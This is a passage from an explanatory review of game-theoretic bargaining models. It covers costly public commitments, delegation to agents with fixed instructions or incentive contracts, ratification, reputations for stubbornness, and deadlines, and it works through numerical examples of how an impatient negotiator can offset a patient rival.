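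The term in square brackets is the ratio of what the two sides lose, per unit of their shares, when a round fails. In the running example it is 0.10/0.01, or 10. With equal concession costs, the patient side therefore gets ten times as much as the impatient side, which gets 9.1, the same as in ordinary bargaining with rapid offers. The impatient side gets 50 if its concession cost is ten times its rival's, and 90.9 if it is a hundred times as large.

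A side can make up for being less patient than its rival with a proportionally higher concession cost. A side that loses ten times as much from delay as its rival needs ten times the concession cost to get an even split. If the rival's discount factor were 0.999, the same side would need a hundred times the concession cost. A demand that is only costly to withdraw therefore becomes less effective as the rival's patience grows, whereas a permanent, irrevocable demand works however patient the rival is.

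A side can learn little from its own cost of backing down unless it also knows its rival's. If the patient side also raises its cost tenfold, the impatient side is back to 9.1. The tactic works best against a rival that answers to nobody and can back down at no cost. If the patient side's cost is close to zero and the impatient side's is 20, the impatient side gets at least about two-thirds of the surplus.

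The comparison also depends on how much each side values a unit. Dutta borrows an example from Ehud Kalai in which two players divide 100 chips. If each chip is worth a dollar to both players and they are otherwise alike, each gets 50 chips. If a chip is worth three dollars to player 1 and still one dollar to player 2, the formula gives player 1 only 25 chips, and both end up with $75. The penalty depends on the number of chips a player concedes, not their value. Player 1 has more money at stake when a round fails, so the same penalty does less to keep player 1 from conceding. A bargainer who values each unit more therefore gets fewer units, and needs a larger penalty to make up for it.

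### What the formula assumes

The formula gives a single answer only when both concession costs are very high. At lower costs, the model gives a range of answers, and the table shows this range for the running example.

| Impatient side's marginal cost | Patient side's marginal cost | Least the impatient side gets | Most it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 60.0 |
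| 20 | 2 | 40.0 | 51.2 |
| 200 | 20 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| 200 | 2 | 87.0 | 91.0 |

At a marginal cost of 20, a negotiator who publicly demanded 51 and accepted 50 would suffer a penalty of 20 units, a fifth of the surplus. Few voters or union members react that strongly to such a small retreat. At more ordinary marginal costs, such as 2 and 0.2, the tenfold ratio still helps the impatient side, but the model provides little information about how much.

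Dutta also assumes that the sides won't stay with one outcome if both prefer another that they expect to reach later. This condition, which economists call renegotiation-proofness, rules out delay. If the sides would agree on a split after three failed rounds, they may as well agree on it now. Dutta thinks the condition suits negotiators who know each other well. The same range follows if the sides ignore the history of the talks and behave the same way in every round.

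Strangers may not agree immediately, because custom may require them to open with extreme demands and soften them round by round. If the sides think a single round of delay is possible, the range for the impatient side's share at costs of 20 and 2 widens to between 26 and 68. With no limit on delay, Dutta's bounds allow that side anything from 9.5 to 98.5. Raising the costs does not fix this, because higher costs also make longer delays possible, and the sides can use the prospect of delay to support very unequal divisions.

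Some of these delays favour the impatient side. It loses ten times as much as its rival from one round of waiting, but less than seven times as much over eleven rounds, when it loses about 69 percent of what it expects and its rival loses about 10 percent. If the sides' demands may depend on how many rounds have passed, but not on what either side did in them, the most the impatient side could get rises from 51 to about 62, while the least it could get stays at 40.

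Another assumption is that the penalty applies only within a round. A side that accepts its rival's offer incurs the penalty, but one that lets the round fail and returns with a smaller demand does not. Dutta argues that audiences notice an open concession more readily than a quiet change of position, and gives the example of the 1985–1988 talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room to compromise. In a later round they effectively retreated from that demand by avoiding the question of sovereignty, and did not face the same constraint.

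Other models let a bargainer commit only once and penalize her if she ever settles for less. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Levenotoğlu and Tarar 2005) shows that such a public commitment still provides leverage, although negotiators with similar penalties can end up in a prisoner's dilemma when both make one. Muthoo's model also attaches the penalty to the final settlement. With unequal patience added, its formula approaches Dutta's as the penalties grow, since the 1s again become negligible. The one-for-one trade-off therefore does not seem to depend on whether the penalty lapses after each round.

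Finally, both sides must know the costs when they make their demands. If they do not, as in Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, the talks can end in impasse. Real negotiators can rarely measure how much backing down would hurt a rival, so the formula is better for showing which changes would help a bargainer than for predicting what she will get.

### Commitments that rarely hold

Many public demands are weak in another way, because the bargainer can usually drop them without penalty. In Tatur's model of this case, two sides announce demands and try to commit to them, but each attempt has only a small probability of success. Each side sees that the other has tried but not whether it succeeded. A side whose attempt failed may insist or compromise. If both compromise, they settle at a point between their demands, and if both insist, they lose the deal.

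When each attempt to commit has only a small chance of succeeding, both sides always try, and their demands are slightly incompatible. Suppose the chance is 1 percent and any compromise falls halfway between the two demands. The two sides of the running example would each demand about 50.5 and nearly always settle on 50. Both would be unable to back down in only about one in 10,000 negotiations.

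The gap between the demands stays small because each side weighs a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. By insisting, a side gains half the gap if its rival is free to compromise, but loses almost its entire share if the rival is not. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that each side's attempt succeeds, and let g be the gap. Side 1 is indifferent between insisting and compromising when g/2 is roughly p2·z1, and side 2 when g/2 is roughly p1·z2. Together these give

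z1/z2 = p1/p2.

A side that is three times as likely as its rival to be unable to retreat gets about 75. In a more general version, Tatur finds that a side's share depends on how often it faces some penalty for retreating, as long as a prohibitive one is possible. Larger penalties often don't increase that share. In Dutta's limit, by contrast, doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving the loss from delay.

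In Tatur's model, a side that haggles better, so that compromises usually fall closer to its demand, ends up with less. Its rival gains little from compromising and so is more inclined to insist, which forces the better haggler to open with a more modest demand.

Patience plays no part in any of this, because a clash destroys the deal and does not merely postpone it. With equal chances of being bound, the impatient side of the running example would get half. A rough extension, which Tatur does not make, lets the sides try again one period after a clash. Insisting against a committed rival would then cost side 1 only (1 − d1)·z1, and the same indifference conditions would give

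z2/z1 = [(1 − d1)/(1 − d2)]·(p2/p1).

This is Dutta's formula with the concession cost replaced by the probability of being unable to back down. If that probability were the same for both sides, the impatient side would again get 9.1. To get half, it would have to be ten times as likely as its rival to be unable to back down.

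## Delegation to inflexible agents

A bargainer who would give way in person can send a delegate, who bargains for her under instructions or with incentives of his own. Schelling thought a delegate could help either because nobody can change his instructions in time or because his incentives differ from hers. The delegate may be paid for different results or may mind waiting more or less than she does, and these two differences have different effects against a patient rival.

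### No authority to concede

In one version of Schelling's house sale, the buyer is an agent for a board of directors. The board has authorized him to pay at most $16,000, and its rules prevent it from meeting again for several months. If the seller knows this, the limit works as well as the bet did. The American executive branch has a similar advantage in international negotiations when a law fixes its position and Congress will clearly not reconvene in time to change it. If the executive were free to bargain, its partners would expect it to concede rather than end the talks.

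Suppose the impatient side of the running example sends a delegate who may not accept less than 60. This works like an irrevocable demand for 60. The patient side accepts 40 at once, and the delegate can ask for 60.4 if he proposes first. The impatient side would get 9.2 if it bargained for itself.

People may also resent a delegate's refusal less than a principal's. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, gwillen compares a family pizzeria, which might sell a more expensive slice for the price of one that has run out, with a chain whose staff aren't allowed to do so. A sign saying that all prices are final would have the same effect but might annoy customers, whereas they see limits on what employees may do as normal.

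### Pay that makes conceding unattractive

The principal can also let the delegate accept any offer but change how he is paid for it. An ordinary commission does not help. Suppose the delegate receives 5 percent of whatever he obtains and is as impatient as his principal. He compares 5 percent of an offer now with 5 percent of a larger share next period. The 5 percent cancels out, so he settles for the same 9.2 that the principal would have accepted. Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, prove this for any contract that combines an advance payment with a fixed percentage.

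A flat fee for reaching any deal leaves the principal worse off. Schelling mentions agents whose reward depends more on whether they reach agreement than on the terms. A delegate on a flat fee would accept an offer close to zero, since refusing it would only postpone his fee, even though his principal could have got 8.3 by bargaining directly.

A contract that pays only if the delegate brings home at least 60 does help. He earns nothing by accepting 59, so the patient side has to offer 60. But he has no reason to try for more. Cai and Cont study a contract that gives him one. It pays a commission on the amount above a minimum, z, and charges him if he settles for less. Let x be the impatient side's share when its delegate proposes, y its share when the patient side proposes, and c the commission rate. The usual indifference conditions become

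c·(y − z) = d1·c·(x − z)

100 − x = d2·(100 − y)

The commission rate cancels out again, which leaves

x = z + r·(100 − z), where r = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

Here r is the first proposer's share in Rubinstein's model, which is 0.092 in the running example. With a minimum of 60, the impatient side gets 63.7. The two sides in effect bargain only over the remaining 40, so the rival's patience helps it only in dividing that 40.

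### A more patient delegate

The factor d1 in these formulas belongs to the delegate, because he decides whether to wait. If the impatient side hires someone with a discount factor of 0.99 and pays him a plain 5 percent commission, he and the patient side bargain as equals, except that whoever proposes first has a small advantage. He gets 49.7 if he responds and 50.3 if he proposes first, which leaves the impatient side with 47.7 after his commission. The sides agree at once, so the impatient side never has to wait.

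A delegate of this kind has to be as patient as the rival. Against a rival with a discount factor of 0.999, he would get only about 9.1. A minimum of 60 would protect his principal in either case.

| Who bargains for the impatient side | Its share as first proposer, before paying the delegate |
|---|---|
| The impatient side itself | 9.2 |
| An equally impatient delegate on a plain commission | 9.2 |
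| A patient delegate on a plain commission | 50.3 |
| An equally impatient delegate with orders to accept no less than 60 | 60.4 |
| An equally impatient delegate paid only on what exceeds 60 | 63.7 |
| A patient delegate paid only on what exceeds 60 | 80.1 |

The gains in the table require that the rival knows the delegate's instructions or incentives, that the principal cannot change them secretly, and that the rival cannot bypass the delegate.

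### Can the rival see the contract?

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome of a game the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, so in the running example any division that uses up the whole 100 qualifies. This helps the impatient side less than it seems to, because in Cai and Cont's description of the result, every principal can hire a delegate and has no trouble controlling him. Contracts could therefore support 91 for the patient side as easily as 91 for the impatient one.

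If a contract is secret, the rival cannot react to its actual terms and acts on its guess about them. The principal can then do no better than hire a delegate who responds as she would herself. For example, if the patient side ignores claims of a minimum of 60 and offers 8.3, the impatient side wants a delegate who will accept. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concludes that unobservable contracts do not work as commitments, in the sense that they leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. This holds when everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of controlling an agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

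Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, point out that a secret contract could matter even if it adds no new Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium may rest on an empty threat, such as a vow to refuse any offer below 60, and the contract could make that threat believable.

In their example, the proposer makes a single offer. A low offer gives him $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains for himself accepts the low offer. He could instead hire a delegate under a tough contract, which pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. The proposer sees whether there is a delegate but not the terms of the contract. In some equilibria the responder hires nobody and gets $1, while in others he hires a delegate and the proposer makes the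 high offer.

Koçkesen and Ok think hiring is the more reasonable prediction if it costs less than $4 in all. A responder would not pay for a delegate who accepts the same low offer, so the proposer should infer that the contract is tough. The inference is weaker when people have other reasons to hire someone. A seller may hire an estate agent for the agent's knowledge of the local market, so the buyer learns little from the hiring. The model excludes such reasons because its delegate exerts no effort and knows nothing the principal does not.

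Katz also finds that contract terms adopted purely to motivate an agent or share risk with him may commit him as a side effect. Car sales may be an example. Cai and Cont cite a report that most American car salesmen earn 25 to 30 percent of the gross profit on each car, calculated from the dealer's invoice price. Manufacturers later repay the dealer 2 or 3 percent of that price and add other incentives, so the car costs the dealer less than the invoice shows. A salesman paid this way will not sell below invoice, even when the dealer would still make a profit. Customers who know how car salesmen are usually paid can work this out without seeing his contract.

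### Can the principal change the contract?

Suppose the surplus turns out to be 58 and the delegate's minimum is 60. Principal and delegate would both gain by lowering the minimum. Cai and Cont note that if they can lower it when a deal would otherwise fail, there is no strong reason they could not do so in other cases. The patient side can then refuse 40 of the original 100 and wait for the delegate to get new instructions.

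Changing the contract takes time, however. In *Delegated bargaining and renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001), an intermediary can interrupt his talks with a buyer to renegotiate his contract with the seller. This delay preserves part of the commitment, and delegation always brings some gain if the players are patient enough. In a market where people search for trading partners, the gain shrinks as search becomes more efficient.

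The gain may be small when the rival is very patient, because instructions that take time to change are in effect a commitment that lasts only a fixed time. By a rough calculation outside their model, if changing the instructions took ten periods and the patient side then got its usual 91, the delegate could hold out for only 18.

Reputation can discourage changes too. In Cai and Cont's example, an owner of several car dealerships will find it hard to relax one manager's minimum without relaxing the others'. They also observe that contracts open to renegotiation usually keep some commitment value only if the delegate knows something his principal does not. One plausible reason is that the principal cannot tell whether a delegate who asks for a lower minimum really needs it.

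### Can the rival get round the delegate?

The patient side has a strong incentive to bypass the delegate. It keeps about 36 when it faces the delegate paid only on what exceeds 60, but about 91 when it bargains with the impatient side itself. If the impatient side would answer the telephone, the patient side should call and refuse to meet the delegate. As a reply to gwillen's post points out, the chain store's position is so firm because the person who could make an exception is not there.

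The rival can also try to bribe the delegate. With a 5 percent commission on what exceeds 60, and a 5 percent charge on any shortfall, the delegate would lose less than 3 by accepting 8.3 instead of 63.7. The rival would gain about 55 and could easily compensate him. In theory a tiny commission is enough to make the minimum effective, but it also makes the delegate cheap to bribe. Cai and Cont assume that the delegate and the buyer cannot collude, and suggest that the law or the delegate's concern for his reputation may sometimes prevent it. Schelling mentions a more practical precaution, used by employers who rotate watchmen or assign them in random pairs to make bribes harder to exploit.

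### Ratification

Ratification reverses the roles in delegation, because the negotiator benefits from limits set by the people who must approve the deal. She can tell her rival that they would reject his offer, even if she would accept it.

In political science, the Schelling conjecture is the idea that domestic hawks help a negotiator abroad. Robert Putnam restated it in 1988 in terms of the win-set, the set of agreements that a country's domestic constituency prefers to the status quo. He argued that a negotiator with a smaller win-set can obtain better terms. But Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a small win-set may also exclude agreements that would have been good for her.

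A legislature that votes only once and would get nothing from an impasse does not help the impatient side, because it would ratify 8.3 rather than have no deal. To help, it must either prefer no deal to a poor one or be able to send the negotiators back for a better one. Humphreys models a ratifier who can send them back in every round and who receives a fraction of what one negotiator obtains.

If this ratifier is more patient than the negotiator, the division is the same as if the rival were bargaining with the ratifier directly. With a ratifier whose discount factor is 0.99, the impatient side would get 50.3 as first proposer. A ratifier with no stake in the outcome has no effect, since he gains nothing by holding out, but any positive stake, however small, has the full effect. This last result is hard to believe when the ratifier receives a thousandth of the proceeds and the rival could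 win him over very cheaply.

As an exception, Humphreys finds that a ratifier can make both negotiators worse off when they are very impatient and the issues are hard to trade against each other. The offer that satisfies the ratifier may give up something that both negotiators wanted.

Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, show that a group may get a larger share by requiring a supermajority to approve a deal. Suppose the minimum offers that a union's members would accept are spread evenly between 0 and 100. An offer of 50 would win a simple majority, but a two-thirds rule would force the employer to offer about 67. Haller and Holden also stress the danger that a minority can then reject a deal that would benefit the group.

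Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* (2024) likewise finds that a group's total share rises with the majority it requires but does not depend on the group's size. The University of Utah's account of their work, *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, gives the example of a treaty between the United States and Mexico that needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators. This two-thirds rule limited Mexico's ability to play the American states off against one another.

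The evidence from actual negotiations is less encouraging. Hug and König (2002) note that a well-known set of case studies found little general support for Putnam's simple hypothesis. This may be partly because a hawkish legislature helps its government only up to a point, as in earlier work cited by König and Slapin (2004). If the two disagree too much, the outcome reflects the legislature's preferences rather than the government's.

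### What inflexibility costs

A delegate often learns things during the talks that his principal did not know when she hired him. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be 100 or 30, and the impatient side must set its delegate's minimum before it knows which. A minimum of 30 always produces a deal and brings in 33 on average. A minimum of 99 brings in about 49.5 on average, so the impatient side would choose it. In half of all negotiations, however, the delegate would discover that only 30 was available and, unable to lower the minimum, would reach an impasse.

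Cai and Cont work out a larger example, in which a seller hires a delegate to deal with a buyer. The good is worth between 10 and 950 to the buyer, with every value equally likely, and the delegate learns the true value when they meet. The seller does best with a minimum price between 365 and 390, depending on how able the delegate is. About 39 percent of the negotiations then fail, which wastes 16 percent of the total gains from trade. The seller's expected gain still rises by more than 65 percent, while the buyer's falls by more than half. When the seller knows more about the buyer, she may not have to lose sales to get a better price. If all values are equally likely and the lowest is at least half the highest, she sets the minimum price at the lowest value, and no negotiations fail.

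A minimum also weakens the delegate's reason to work hard. If better preparation raised his bargaining share, r, by ten percentage points, it would bring in 10 more without a minimum but only 4 more with a minimum of 60. Cai and Cont therefore find that a seller should give an able delegate a lower minimum, a higher commission and more discretion. The conflict does not arise if the delegate's effort goes into finding buyers, since the seller benefits from the whole price whenever the delegate finds one.

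When the rival is very patient, r is close to zero and the delegate can get almost nothing above his minimum. Cai and Cont show that the best minimum for a delegate with no bargaining power equals the price a shop would post if it refused to haggle. The principal might as well post that price then and save the delegate's pay.

A patient delegate on a plain commission avoids most of these losses. He divides a surplus of 30 as evenly as one of 100, and has no minimum that could block a deal. But his principal has to trust what he tells her. Kosterina (2021), in *Delegated Bargaining*, studies a principal who does not know the cost of an agreement but can delegate to a biased agent who does. In some equilibria the parties agree immediately, and in others there is wasteful delay.

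The patient side can hire a delegate too. If both sides' delegates have orders to accept no less than 60, their demands add up to 120 and they cannot agree. Both principals might have accepted 50, but neither delegate has the authority to do so. If the principals made their orders credible by making themselves unreachable, the delegates cannot ask for new instructions before the deal is lost.

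## Reputations for stubbornness, and deadlines

A rival often cannot tell whether a delegate really has orders to refuse 59 or only claims to. If some bargainers truly cannot give way, this doubt may help others who pretend they can't either, and the rival has to decide how long to hold out against them.

Game theorists study reputations for stubbornness using the obstinate type, a bargainer who always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Each side has some chance, z, of being obstinate, and only that side knows whether it is. A flexible side, which is free to concede, can imitate the obstinate type for as long as it benefits from doing so.

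Circumstances as well as character can make a bargainer obstinate. A delegate may have fixed orders, or a leader may stand to lose office by retreating. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, gives the example of Theresa May's "red lines" in the Brexit talks. Leaders usually know better than their foreign counterparts how much abandoning such a position would hurt them at home. Obstinate bargainers may also persist over time. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2003 model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi in which flexible bargainers bear a small penalty for being more sophisticated, which is enough to keep some obstinate ones in the population.

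### When only one side may be obstinate

Roger Myerson analysed the simplest case in his 1991 textbook, *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict*. The two sides take turns making offers. One of them may be obstinate, and everyone knows that the other is not. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the impatient side of the running example is obstinate and demands 60. Myerson showed that even a flexible impatient side gets close to 60 if offers follow each other quickly. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, point out that as the time between offers shrinks to zero, neither the size of the chance nor the two sides' relative patience matters.

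The patient side cannot go on refusing 40 forever. It refuses only because it expects a better offer soon, and each time none comes, it has more reason to think its rival is stubborn. By some date it is sure of this and accepts 40.

At the start of the last month before that date, a flexible impatient side could get 60 by insisting for one more month. Waiting would reduce its payoff by about 0.5, so it won't settle for less than about 59.5. The patient side can therefore gain at most 0.5 by refusing 40, and would lose about 0.03 by waiting a month. It will refuse only if there is at least a 1 in 16 chance that the impatient side gives in early in the month. On the last day both amounts are about thirty times smaller, so the required chance is still 1 in 16, as it is in the last hour. The impatient side would have to keep giving in with that probability, over and over, as the date approached.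 But it gives in only if it is flexible, and the chance of that is 99 percent. After about 70 repetitions, the total chance that it had given in would reach that limit.

The patient side can hold out for only about 70 rounds, so if the rounds are short, it gives in almost at once. This figure comes from a rough calculation, not from Myerson's proof, and assumes that the patient side makes all the offers. With daily offers, the patient side could hold out for about ten weeks, and the impatient side would get about 59. With monthly offers, the impatient side would get about 40. Offers have to be more frequent against a more patient rival. A rival with a discount rate of 0.001 could hold out for roughly 600 rounds, so even daily offers would get the impatient side only about 51.

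The result also depends on the obstinate type never accepting less than it demands. Abreu and Gul consider a type who demands a certain share but would take 80 percent of it. If an obstinate impatient side demanded 60 but would take 48, the patient side would have a reason to offer 48, and the details of the bargaining procedure could matter again. In 2011, Alexander Wolitzky raised a similar problem, in which some bargainers imitate an obstinate type for a long time and then concede to any demand. If these imitators are more common than truly obstinate bargainers, a rival who meets a stubborn opponent does better to wait.

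Outside options can make a reputation for obstinacy worthless. Suppose the patient side could leave the talks and collect 50 elsewhere. It would leave once convinced that it would never get more than 40, so the impatient side would gain nothing by convincing it. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that when both sides have such alternatives, neither tries to build a reputation, and they agree at once on Rubinstein's division. An outside option of 50 doesn't help the patient side in ordinary bargaining, but it protects that side against a stubborn demand for 60.

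### When both sides may be obstinate

Abreu and Gul allow either side to be obstinate. They first show that when offers are frequent, the talks become a war of attrition, in which each side can effectively only hold out or concede completely at any moment. This is because a flexible side that softens its demand reveals that it is not obstinate. Like the known flexible side in Myerson's model, it then has to accept its rival's demand almost immediately.

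Let r1 and r2 be the discount rates, and a1 and a2 the two demands as fractions of the surplus. By conceding, side 1 would get 1 − a2. Waiting costs it r1·(1 − a2) per unit of time, and if side 2 concedes, it gains a1 + a2 − 1. Each side must be indifferent between waiting and conceding, so if c2 is the rate at which side 2 concedes,

r1·(1 − a2) = c2·(a1 + a2 − 1), and so c2 = r1·(1 − a2)/(a1 + a2 − 1).

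Suppose both sides of the running example demand 60, and the impatient side has a discount rate of 0.10 and the patient side 0.01. Each would get 40 by conceding and would gain 20 more if the other conceded. The impatient side loses 4 by waiting a year, so the patient side must concede at a rate of 0.20 a year to keep it indifferent between waiting and conceding. The patient side loses only 0.4 by waiting a year, so the impatient side needs to concede at a rate of only 0.02 a year.

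It may seem odd that the side that minds delay less concedes ten times as fast. But this is to its advantage. When a side might well have conceded and did not, its rival has stronger evidence that it is obstinate. If a side concedes at the rate c, its reputation, the chance that it is obstinate given that it has held out so far, grows in proportion to e^(c·t). It starts at z and reaches 1 after

T = −ln(z)/c.

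With z equal to 0.01 on both sides, this takes 23 years for the patient side and 230 years for the impatient side.

In equilibrium, however, both sides must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same moment. Suppose the impatient side became certain first. If it were flexible, it would then concede at once, because it would know that its rival never will. A flexible patient side would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, but then the impatient side would have no reason to wait.

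The impatient side's reputation therefore needs a head start, and the only way to provide one is for the impatient side to concede at the very beginning with some probability. Its rival then has a good reason to take it seriously if it doesn't concede. With side 1 as the impatient side, the required probability is

1 − z1·z2^(−c1/c2),

which comes to about 0.98. If the impatient side is still holding out after that, the chance that it is obstinate has jumped from 1 percent to 63 percent. A flexible impatient side can expect 40, and a flexible patient side almost 60. The figure of 40 looks good next to 9.1, but it only reflects the assumption that an obstinate patient side would demand no more than 60.

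The impatient side avoids having to concede at the start if its chance of being obstinate, z1, is at least z2^(c1/c2), where z2 is the rival's chance. With an exponent of 0.1 and a rival whose chance is 0.001, the impatient side needs a chance of about 0.5. If the rival's discount rate were 0.001, it would need a chance of 0.93. Abreu and Gul show that as one side becomes infinitely more patient than the other, it gets its greediest demand from any flexible opponent.

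Evenly matched sides can also lose part of the surplus to delay. If two equally patient sides with the same chance of being obstinate both demand 60 percent of the surplus, neither concedes at the start, and each expects to get no more than 40 percent. Delay therefore wastes at least a fifth of the surplus, even though the talks fail for good only if both sides are obstinate.

### Why patience returns

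Abreu and Gul also consider the case where obstinacy becomes very rare on both sides, while the two probabilities of obstinacy stay in rough proportion. Both sides then need a long time to build a reputation because they start with almost none. Over that time, a moderate difference in their starting points has little effect, and the side whose reputation grows more slowly concedes at the start with a probability close to 1.

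A side's reputation grows faster the more its rival loses by waiting, so the side that loses less by waiting wins. When both sides demand 60, that is the patient side. If the set of obstinate demands is rich, meaning that there are obstinate types of every kind from modest to greedy, a flexible side can choose which type to imitate. A modest demand strengthens its position, because the rival gives up more each day by refusing a generous offer.

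Suppose the impatient side demands 9 and the patient side demands 95. The impatient side loses 0.5 by waiting a year, a tenth of the 5 it could have by conceding. The patient side loses 0.91, a hundredth of the 91 it could have, so it gives in. If the patient side instead demands 90 and the impatient side 20, the impatient side loses 1 a year by waiting and the patient side loses 0.8, so the impatient side gives in. The losses are equal when the demands are 9.1 and 90.9, which are the shares in Rubinstein's model with rapid offers. Each side can secure its share by demanding it, so neither can get more.

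In this limit, the chance of being obstinate does nothing to offset the rival's patience. But Abreu and Gul show that if the patient side's chance of being obstinate vanishes while the impatient side's stays fixed, the impatient side gets its greediest demand, which is essentially Myerson's result again. An impatient side gains from its reputation only to the extent that people believe it is much more likely than its rival to be obstinate.

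Shinsuke Kambe's *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999) shows how much more likely it has to be. In this model, both sides are flexible when they choose their demands and may demand anything. Each then becomes bound to its demand with probability z, and its rival cannot see whether this has happened. A side that demands too much loses the race and ends up conceding, while one that demands too little gets less when its rival accepts. In equilibrium, the two sides therefore choose demands that add up to the surplus and would lead to a tie in the race. They agree immediately. Side i's share is

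r_j·ln z_j/(r_i·ln z_i + r_j·ln z_j).

Fanning and Wolitzky's survey has ln z_i in the numerator, which cannot be right because the two shares would then not sum to one. The table applies the corrected formula to the running example.

| Chance that the impatient side is bound | Chance that the patient side is bound | Impatient side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 23.1 |
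| 50% | 1% | 39.9 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 49.9 |
| 90% | 1% | 81.4 |

The shares depend on the logarithms of the chances, so raising the impatient side's chance of being bound from 1 to 10 percent adds less than 8 percentage points to its share. It does really well only if it is almost certain to be bound, and a theory of reputation is hardly needed to explain why a commitment that certain works. Kambe's 1994 working paper of the same title adds that the outcome depends little on the bargaining procedure when offers are frequent.

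These models assume either that an obstinate type cannot choose its demand or, in Kambe's case, that bargainers don't know in advance whether they will be bound to their demands. Sanktjohanser drops both assumptions. In her model, a stubborn bargainer knows that she will never be able to retreat, and picks her demand accordingly. When stubbornness is rare, the equilibrium outcome is no longer unique. The two sides are equally patient and the equilibria are symmetric, so the outcomes differ in how much of the surplus is lost to delay. When stubbornness is common, the two sides either agree immediately or face very long delays.

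Sanktjohanser thinks stubbornness is common in many settings, citing eBay data in which a significant share of negotiations end in disagreement after a delay. Evidence from real negotiations doesn't fit a pure war of attrition very well. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 12* that one side rarely concedes completely in union contracts, and that more recent studies find many bargainers split the difference.

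An impatient side could also use a demand that rises over time. In Wolitzky's *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (2012), a bargainer announces how her demand will change and becomes bound to this plan with probability z. If she demands a share of 1/(1 − ln z) and raises it at her own discount rate to make up for any delay, she guarantees herself that share against a flexible rival. With z equal to 0.01, she can secure about 18 out of 100, whatever the two discount rates are. This is far less than Myerson's model would give her, but the guarantee requires only that her rival act sensibly on some belief about what she will do, even a mistaken one.

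Uncertainty about patience can help even more. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, study a bargainer whose rival does not know which of two discount factors she has. If there is also a tiny chance that either side is one of many fixed-demand types, the bargainer gets about what she would get if she were known to be the more patient type. In the running example, an impatient side that might have a discount rate of 0.01 could therefore expect about half of the surplus. The result fails if fixed-demand types can also delay their first offer, because a patient bargainer can then show her patience by waiting.

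### Deadlines

A deadline counters patience more directly, since no deal is possible after it. Suppose a coin toss decides which side in the running example makes the last offer. Whoever wins the toss takes everything, so each side expects 50. One period earlier, waiting for the toss is worth 45 to the impatient side and 49.5 to the patient side. If the patient side makes the offer then, it has to offer 45, and if the impatient side makes it, it can keep 50.5. Without a deadline, the impatient side would get about 9.

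The effect is weaker when the deadline is further away. If the sides take turns making offers until the coin toss, the impatient side gets about 32 with ten periods left, 22 with twenty and 11 with fifty. An impatient side therefore does better with an earlier deadline.

Who makes the last offer matters just as much. If everyone knows the patient side will make it, the impatient side gets nothing on the last day and at most 1 a period earlier. If the impatient side is sure to make it, that side gets between 90 and 100 a period earlier. A deadline makes patience matter less but doesn't by itself favour either side, because the outcome then depends on who can make or refuse an offer at the end.

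A deadline with an uncertain date works like the risk that the opportunity will disappear, adding the same amount to both sides' discount rates. The impatient side would get 35 with a 10 percent risk each year and 48 with a risk equivalent to a rate of 1 per year.

*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) combines obstinate types with an uncertain deadline that can arrive at any time up to a known final date. If the obstinate types have fixed demands and are extremely rare, the division is close to the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient either side is. In the running example, that solution is 50 each.

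This happens because, when obstinacy is rare, the race to build a reputation lasts until close to the final date. By then, the risk of losing the deal outweighs ordinary impatience. Suppose the impatient side demands 50 and the patient side demands 60. Early on, the impatient side loses 4 from a year of waiting and the patient side loses 0.5, so the patient side has the advantage. Once the deadline risk exceeds a rate of about 0.35 a year, the patient side loses more by waiting, because it risks losing 50 and its rival only 40. As the final date approaches, the risk rises without limit, so the impatient side's reputation eventually grows faster and that side wins the race.

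Fanning also considers obstinate types with more complex strategies, who can change their demands over time. The outcome then tends to that of an alternating-offers game with the same deadline and no obstinate types. There, what a bargainer can demand depends on how much time is left, and patience matters again when the deadline is far away. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that a side which demands more than its alternating-offers share at that moment loses more from delay than a rival who demands only his own share, and so loses the race. An impatient side can therefore rely on an even split only if its rival believes that stubborn people never change their demands.

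The model with fixed demands also predicts that some agreements come at the start, many come just before the deadline, few come in between, and some talks fail. Laboratory bargainers also tend to settle late. According to Brown University's profile *Jack Fanning*, his interest in the subject began in the summer of 2011, when the US Congress argued for weeks over the debt ceiling and reached a deal just in time to avoid a default. In the *Supplement to “Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines”* (2016), Fanning shows that the results extend to a deadline that everyone knows exactly, as long as nobody knows how long it will take to complete a deal. On transfer deadline days in professional sports, for example, two teams can agree before midnight and still lose the deal because one fails to finish the paperwork.

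A date on which the sides will learn something can cause delay instead. Fanning and Wolitzky summarize a 2018 model in which an event such as an election will change what each side loses by waiting, but nobody knows in which direction. Both sides make aggressive demands and wait, each hoping that the event will weaken the other. A side that proposes a compromise beforehand only gives its rival a better fallback, and so more reason to wait. An impatient side should be careful about tying the end of the talks to such an event.

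### Who can set a deadline

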